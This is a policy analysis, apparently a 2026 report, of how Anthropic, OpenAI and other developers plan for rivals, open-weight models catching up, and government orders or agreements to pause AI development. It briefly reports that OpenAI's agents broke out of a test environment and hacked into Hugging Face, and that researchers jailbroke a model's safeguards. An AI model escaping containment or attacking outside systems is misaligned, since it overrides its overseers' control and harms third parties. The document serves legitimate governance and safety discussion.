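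Amodei believes a responsible company gains influence by attracting talented staff, because rivals copy its practices to compete for them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leader, but adds in a footnote that it "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. His argument therefore supports staying near the frontier, but leaves open how far back a company could fall before its influence faded. A drawback of making restraint conditional is that it gives rivals a weaker example to copy.

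If all three claims hold, they justify making some promises conditional. They do not settle who should bear the burden of proof, and on that question the argument fits OpenAI's default at least as well as Anthropic's. They also leave a coordination problem. Suppose two leading companies each promise to be strict if the other is. Both being strict is stable, but so is both being lax, because neither company has promised to move first. To get from lax to strict, one company must act alone for a while, or each must be able to see what the other is doing.

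Competition discourages developers from sharing evidence about their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic may well be right about that danger, but if rivals withhold evidence for the same reason, Anthropic will rarely have the "strong evidence" about them that its own commitments require.

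Amodei also promises in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he attaches no condition about rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own reasoning, which implies that stopping alone would leave the field to the least careful developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

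### November 2026: a threshold met in a near-tie

The first real test of Appendix A came within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statements changed over two weeks. On November 2, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated research. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

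A week later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's best model roughly tied Anthropic's on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Anthropic has no duty to delay, because the lead scenario has two conditions and the second is not met. The first is that Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or "will imminently develop" one. The policy applies that label to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic met the threshold through a forecast about its whole research program and didn't name the future models it had in mind. Since the scenario also covers imminent models, this condition probably applies. The second is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and a near-tie with OpenAI suggests otherwise. A tie on general benchmarks doesn't prove that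 OpenAI has automated as much of its research, but Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI hasn't and won't soon.

The scenario about competitors' safety also fails. In September, OpenAI described full safety cases, the structured arguments that would meet the standard, as an "aspirational north star." It is hard to imagine strong evidence that OpenAI can already make such arguments, and Anthropic would need the same evidence for every other company close to the threshold. General upleveling might apply to a particular measure. For example, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If that monitoring were much better than Anthropic's and copying it would cost Anthropic no more than that, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, but could keep training in the meantime.

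The appendix therefore requires no delay at a time when Anthropic believes AI may be starting to accelerate its own development. The company's unconditional plans still apply, as do the rules for its next risk report, due by February 2027. That report may need an outside review, and if Anthropic justifies continuing mainly by pointing to OpenAI, the board and the trust must approve it. On November 10 the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

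Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators.

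Anthropic took these steps alone while nearly tied with its rivals, when the collective-action argument gives the least reason to expect them. The steps are modest, and the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose its position because of the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Amodei hopes to formalize the measures over time. Until he does, Anthropic can shorten or drop them without breaking any commitment in Appendix A.

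## Plans for open-weight models catching up

A careless rival that runs its models on its own servers can still add safeguards or switch a model off. Nobody can do either to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, a closed developer's customers could run a nearly equal model for much less money. The developer's filters and access controls would also protect the public less, because anyone they stopped could download something comparable.

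The commercial and safety problems don't have to arise at the same time. The first depends on how well open-weight models do ordinary paid work, and the second on whether they have a few dangerous abilities. For example, a model could handle a bank's paperwork well but give little useful information about viruses.

### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best closed model,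 Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Epoch AI smooths this out by averaging the lag over a longer period on its own index. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap isn't obviously closing.

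Gaps measured in points can change much faster. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on a separate Intelligence Index at its launch in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points below Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported that publishing the weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December, after closed developers had released stronger models, Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Dborin, in *Prediction*, had used the same index to forecast an open frontier model on December 3, but none had appeared by the end of that day.

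The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. Kimi's results show a similar split. It came within a point of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding benchmark. But 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it placed 13th among all models in a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 sessions with real users.

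All these figures compare models that the public can use. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and the strongest existing models is wider.

### What a shorter lead costs

Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (short pieces of words) that Kimi reads and $10 per million that it writes. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, costs the same as Kimi, so buyers don't always save money by choosing open weights. Ergo is much cheaper. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Opus 5.5, at a tenth of Opus's cost. That makes Ergo a good bargain when software can check its work and try again, but not when mistakes are expensive.

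The length of the lead matters because a closed developer has to recover the cost of training while its model is still better than the free ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $6 billion, the developer sells $3 billion of access a month, and it earns a premium only until an open-weight model catches up. With an eight-month lead, it must keep $750 million a month after the cost of serving customers, or 25% of its revenue. With a three-month lead, it must keep $2 billion a month, or 67%.

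| Assumption (invented numbers) | Monthly margin needed with an eight-month lead | Monthly margin needed with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No margin once the lead ends | $0.75 billion | $2 billion |
| A margin of $0.3 billion a month from the end of the lead until the model is a year old | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| No margin once the lead ends, and the developer holds the finished model back for six weeks | $0.92 billion | $4 billion |

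In the middle row, the developer does better because some customers stay for reliability or support. The last row matters most for safety. A six-week delay for extra testing raises the required margin by less than a quarter when the lead is eight months, but doubles it when the lead is three months. A developer with a short lead is therefore under much more pressure to skip the delay.

That row assumes that open-weight developers keep advancing while the closed model is unreleased. They may instead depend on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If so, they can't start copying the closed model until it is released, and the closed model's developer loses much less by waiting.

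So far, closed models have kept selling with a lead of about four months over open ones. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, attributes this to closed developers' most intelligent models, which keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models take over the old ones at far lower cost. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation work. On this view, a closed developer is safe only as long as it keeps finding new tasks that customers will pay for.

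### What the safeguards would still do

The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) warned that the small gap between open-weight and closed models was already changing the risks. There is now an example in cybersecurity. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to study it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at costs of roughly $1,000. Filters on closed models could not have prevented this, because GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model.

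Filters on closed models would keep some value even after open-weight models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 calculates that its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a home computer. A lone attacker would have to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model, and the host can refuse. An organized group could still manage to run it. Closed developers can also see how people use their models and report an attack that is being prepared, which nobody can do for a model running on an attacker's own machines.

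The filters mainly provide time. If open-weight models trail by three or four months, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available for download about that much later. Software companies can fix many flaws in three months, but that is too little time to prepare defenses against biological weapons. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take several years at best.

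### Anthropic's own documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention open-weight models, but its commitment to maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons does not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic would still have to filter its own models even if a free model offered the same help without filters.

A footnote supports this for novel weapons. The threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would "otherwise" have to recruit, and the footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared its models with whatever was available at the time, each new open-weight release would make them look less dangerous. Once open-weight models caught up, Anthropic's models would add nothing and never cross the threshold. With a 2023 baseline, a model that gives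 such help counts as dangerous no matter how many free models also give it.

Anthropic offers the footnote as an example and attaches it to only one threshold. The footnote also doesn't cover what the industry should do after a model crosses that threshold. For that stage, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that access to its model, or theft of it, would not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't say what "more likely" is measured against. Once a comparable model is free to download, a developer such as Anthropic could easily meet that standard for a model it still classifies as dangerous, by pointing out that attackers no longer need its product.

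Anthropic's rules about competitors also apply to open-weight developers, though it seems to have written them with closed companies in mind. Its promise to match competitors' safety measures holds only if all of them can make strong safety arguments. A company that gives away a highly capable model can't rely on filters or on security against theft, so it would have to show that the model is safe in anyone's hands. If it can't, Anthropic's promise no longer holds, and the company can't fix this by withdrawing the model. The marginal-risk argument becomes easier to make, because Anthropic defines it in terms of risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems, and that word fits a downloaded model better than anything a closed rival could release.

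Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assessed both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. If open-weight models caught up, other developers would have similar models without similar practices, and neither assessment measures how dangerous that would be.

The August report comes closer to addressing the possibility that open-weight models catch up. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discusses how its work speeds up others, who distill its models, use Claude in their own research, pick up its ideas and attract investment by pointing to its success. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The company has thus publicly described how its own work could lead to a dangerous open-weight model,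 but it still judged that continuing to develop AI does more good than harm.

Most of Anthropic's concrete safety goals concern models it controls. For example, one goal was to match its bounty hunters at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The work makes Claude harder to misuse, but it has no effect on an attacker who uses an open-weight model such as Kimi.

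Two other efforts would help protect against attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack with novel weapons and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to one early. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, calls for public and private investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. If open-weight models are only months from catching up, this work deserves a larger share of the effort, but Anthropic hasn't tied its priorities to the size of the gap.

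### Anthropic's position on open weights

Amodei wrote the July statement after reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for one, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good.

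He argues that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing either danger he fears. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so restricting what American companies download would not stop it. He also worries about cyber and biological attacks, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

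He backs three measures instead:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

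The reply rebuts the specific accusation, since a company that cared only about sales would not oppose a ban that kept its customers from switching to cheaper Chinese models. But Anthropic could still be accused of self-interest over the three measures, because each would also tend to lengthen its lead. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but as a closed developer it could respond to a bad result by adding filters, while an open-weight developer would have to make the model itself safe.

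The measures may still be right, because if open weights are riskier, a fair test should be harder for them to pass. But Anthropic's support for the measures is poor evidence of its motives, since a company could support them purely for safety or purely for profit.

Chinese developers also dispute how much they owe to distillation. 佘 reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, improved mainly because of its own technical inventions. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro is further evidence, since it came out after Anthropic had tightened its defenses against copying. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or found a way around the defenses. If Moonshot is largely right, though, a crackdown on distillation would delay Chinese developers less than Amodei hopes.

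All three measures aim to delay or prevent dangerous open-weight models. Amodei notes that nobody can withdraw weights after release, but the statement does not cover what Anthropic would do with its own safeguards, prices or research if such a model came out anyway.

### Developers that give weights away

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do its safety work before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Unlike a filter, this change stays with every copy of the model. But the previous Kimi had scored 33%, so removing the data undid only about a sixth of the increase between versions.

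OpenAI took another approach before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could do with it, and released the models after concluding that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. The test is sensible because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, but the result holds only for the training methods of the time, and attackers can use better ones later.

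OpenAI could use the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework to weaken safeguards on its closed models after another developer releases a comparable open-weight model. The release would be easy to confirm, and almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective, because users can remove those on an open-weight model. OpenAI would still have to judge for itself that weaker safeguards add little to the overall risk, which is easier to conclude when the open-weight model is better.

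The stopping rule in Meta's February 2025 framework covers only "unique" dangers, so it would rarely apply once a capable model is free to download.

| Document | Grade for the safety threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Handled by an exception | The weapons filters stay, but duties to delay depend on rivals, including open-weight ones |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | At least mentioned | It covers distilled models without safeguards; a plan could be in the redacted parts |
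| Anthropic's roadmap | Unknown | Anthropic publishes it in redacted form |
| Anthropic's July 2026 statement | Mentioned | The actions are for governments and come before a release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Handled by an exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's release |
| Meta's February 2025 framework | Handled by an exception | The rule for stopping covers only "unique" dangers |

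A developer would need to write fairly little to earn the rating "planned for". It could commit to acting once its own tests show that a downloadable model can help with biological weapons. It would then warn governments within days, explain which of its filters it will keep and why, and move staff from filtering to detection and defense. Anthropic already runs suitable tests on its own models and has a scaling officer who could take charge.

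The commercial threat gets even less attention in Anthropic's policy. The policy makes the scaling officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", so that officer would have the job of asking for money. But it has no trigger or action for a fall in revenue, even though Anthropic needs money for the security projects, monitoring and testing it promises. The company could have foreseen such a fall, and it warns investors about cheaper models in its securities filing. The grade is therefore "absent", and the gap meets all the conditions for a blind spot.

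Anthropic could fairly object that a safety policy isn't a budget, and that the company could protect safety work by cutting other spending. If so, it could easily promise this in the policy and set a minimum safety budget that would apply even in a price war.

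## Plans for an order, or an agreement, to slow or stop

A price war would leave a developer free to train new models but short of the money to do it. A pause mandate could leave it with plenty of money and with computers it may not use as planned. A halt could come about in four ways:

- A government bars one company's model.
- A law limits how fast all developers may advance.
- Several states agree on a pause.
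- A developer concludes that it should stop for good.

Any plan for an order or agreement to slow or stop has to cover who has the authority to halt particular work, what the company will do about its customers, staff and computing contracts, and how outsiders can check that it has stopped.

### Two early promises

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI made an early promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that project instead. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. In the text reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, a typical trigger for stopping is a better-than-even chance that the other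 project will succeed within two years.

The clause specified when OpenAI would act and what it would do, but OpenAI would have had to judge a rival's chances of success and its values, and the clause left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also put little revenue at risk at the time, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no products to sell. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer include the promise. The omission doesn't formally revoke it, but no rival could now count on OpenAI's help. On the day of the Euronews report, Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft seemed to have lost its AGI clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

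The trigger in OpenAI's Charter no longer seems remote. Anthropic is nearly level with OpenAI and expects its models to speed up AI research considerably. If OpenAI still held to the clause, it would at least have to decide whether Anthropic qualified.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) sorts futures by how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are mostly enough, and in the intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control AI that is much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to collect evidence that safety methods don't work and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. If things were slightly less bad, the world might halt AI progress while safety research caught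 up. Anthropic also warned that the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot.

The closest thing to such a plan in Anthropic's recent statements is a promise to stop, made in a ten-word parenthesis in Amodei's November 2026 essay. It goes further than the 2023 text, which promised evidence and a warning. But Amodei gives no test there for when Anthropic should conclude that safe AI is out of reach, and names nobody to apply one. Anthropic's older promise to pause unilaterally did have thresholds, but the company abandoned it in February.

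Stopping for good would be the most expensive of the four futures for an AI developer. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models for a while, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and its computing contracts run to 2045. It would also have to keep the weights of its last models secure long after those models stopped earning money. In practice, stopping would be close to a bankruptcy, and a living will (a plan for winding down the company) would cover much of what it involves.

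### June 2026: a government bars two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had issued the order on national security grounds.

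The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding but complied.

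Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was a crude way to comply but easy to verify. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Much of the remaining work fell on customers. The firm advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the two models, block or reroute those calls, and record when they did so.

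The damage was limited because older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale and customers had had only three days to build on the new ones. It was also brief. The government restored access to Mythos for a set of American organizations on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls four days later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. General access to Fable returned on July 1.

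To get there, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models, quick notice of serious flaws, and staff and computing for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale has four criteria:

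- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic will start adding protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. This plan has a trigger, an action and people responsible, so a severe jailbreak would count as "planned for". The plan should make another order less likely, but it would not help the company obey one, because the announcement doesn't cover checking nationality. A second order on the same terms would probably cut off every customer again.

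Anthropic had some warning that the government might act against it. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the federal government had already blacklisted the company in March. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that investors should have seen intervention coming, and that he expected another clash within weeks of any settlement. Officials soon targeted OpenAI too, making it delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

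Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to withdraw models. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it. Anthropic complained that the June order came with no specific reasons and outside any process set by statute. That complaint is consistent with the proposal, and fair if the company's account of the jailbreak is right. But although Anthropic wanted the government to be able to withdraw its models, the company had no way to withdraw them from only the people the order covered.

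### What 1,171 employees asked for

On June 4, a week before the order, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic committed only to studying the matter and taking unspecified "actions" toward a credible system. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

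On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The organizers counted 1,171 signatories for the site, and more joined afterwards. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The signatories warned that automated research might push AI's abilities beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

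The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked only for the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this is a request to prepare, and that nobody was asking to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one later.

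The letter binds no company, since its signatories signed as individuals. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that comes closer to asking for a plan. He wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

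### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

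Amodei said pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He was explicit that it does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed itself to the first of his three steps, which is to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government help. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

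The evaluators matter for all four futures because they could check whether a company had stopped what it was supposed to stop. As a precedent, Amodei mentions that some banks have government supervisors working among their staff.

In November Amodei asked for considerably more, outlining a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development generally. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use under a defined procedure, in addition to the power to block releases that he had supported in June.

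Anthropic's own steps are smaller and voluntary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the company's 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. The delay to training the next model runs from November to January and could grow longer. It is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

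### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI has stopped work at least once. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused its training, deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. Nolan also notes OpenAI's pledge to pause development at its "critical" risk level until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the breach might already have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the pledge now applies to an existing model, though OpenAI itself decides when the controls are good enough to continue.

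Two days after Amodei's September essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies supported his call. On September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's promise is hard to check without some measure of how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

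OpenAI has since arranged more outside checks on its models and safeguards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess them from the inside. OpenAI also set rules for settling disputes, publishing findings and disclosing conflicts of interest. A developer ordered to halt would also need a way to stop its AI workloads. OpenAI has introduced Control Room, which the listing of its *Safety* news describes as a new way to track and stop them.

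On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for shared safety standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". So OpenAI, like Anthropic, asks for limits that apply to everyone and expects to keep building within those limits.

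### The argument over a full pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are very large, and he believes people can build AI safely. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from them. Today's models are far more useful to study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

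The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes much of the outline but wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. The two governments would then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

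This plan partly answers Amodei's first objection, because the pause would end if China refused to cooperate. But America's lead is six to twelve months at most, so it could still lose much of its advantage during long talks, and the Chinese government would have a reason to drag them out. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer ideas to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is disputed.

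The deeper disagreement is about how long safety research needs. If one or two more years would be enough, domestic limits might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and that a deal with China is therefore probably unavoidable. Neither side can prove its estimate, so a developer that is unsure which is right has a reason to prepare for the longer halt as well as the shorter one.

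The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain, using its own model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

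In the model, the six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

Amodei can still be right that six weeks is substantial, because he is comparing it with how far his rivals are behind him. A delay by one company may hurt that company considerably but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, which supports his case for a law that covers everyone. Judging this delay by its effect on that date is slightly unfair, though, because Anthropic undertook it mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment.

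### What a limit would do to the computing

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues go into more detail than the developers' letter about what a law might require. They think the US government could impose any of the simpler limits almost immediately:

- **A temporary pause.** Developers stop improving their best models. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing on running models for customers.
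- **Minimum shares of computing.** For example, 70% must go to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the developer publishes. Auditors check the shares.
- **A limit on the models used for AI research.** Developers may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors estimate it, and a company might have to keep the existential risk it causes below 1% a month. The group considers this the best option in principle and the hardest to carry out well.

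The first two would keep the computers busy, which matters to Anthropic because of its contracts. In the first half of 2026, about a fifth of its spending on computing went to serving customers. If total spending stayed the same, it would have to serve about three and a half times as much to reach a 70% share, and five times as much to reach 100%. It might have to cut prices to find enough buyers, but its revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, and at that rate demand could fill a 70% share within a year. Many researchers would have to move to safety work or leave.

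An order that also stopped sales would be harder for Anthropic to withstand. Its commitments for the twelve months after September come to about $1.4 billion a week, and most of the value of its original contracts was non-cancellable. It has enough cash to survive some weeks without sales, but customers who could leave without notice might not come back.

### Whether asking for rules is a form of planning

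A developer could object that this criticism is unfair, because companies that didn't want to think about a halt would be unlikely to ask for governments to have the power to impose one. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let officials stop its training, and it has already tried two of the measures involved. OpenAI has shut down a model and let assessors in.

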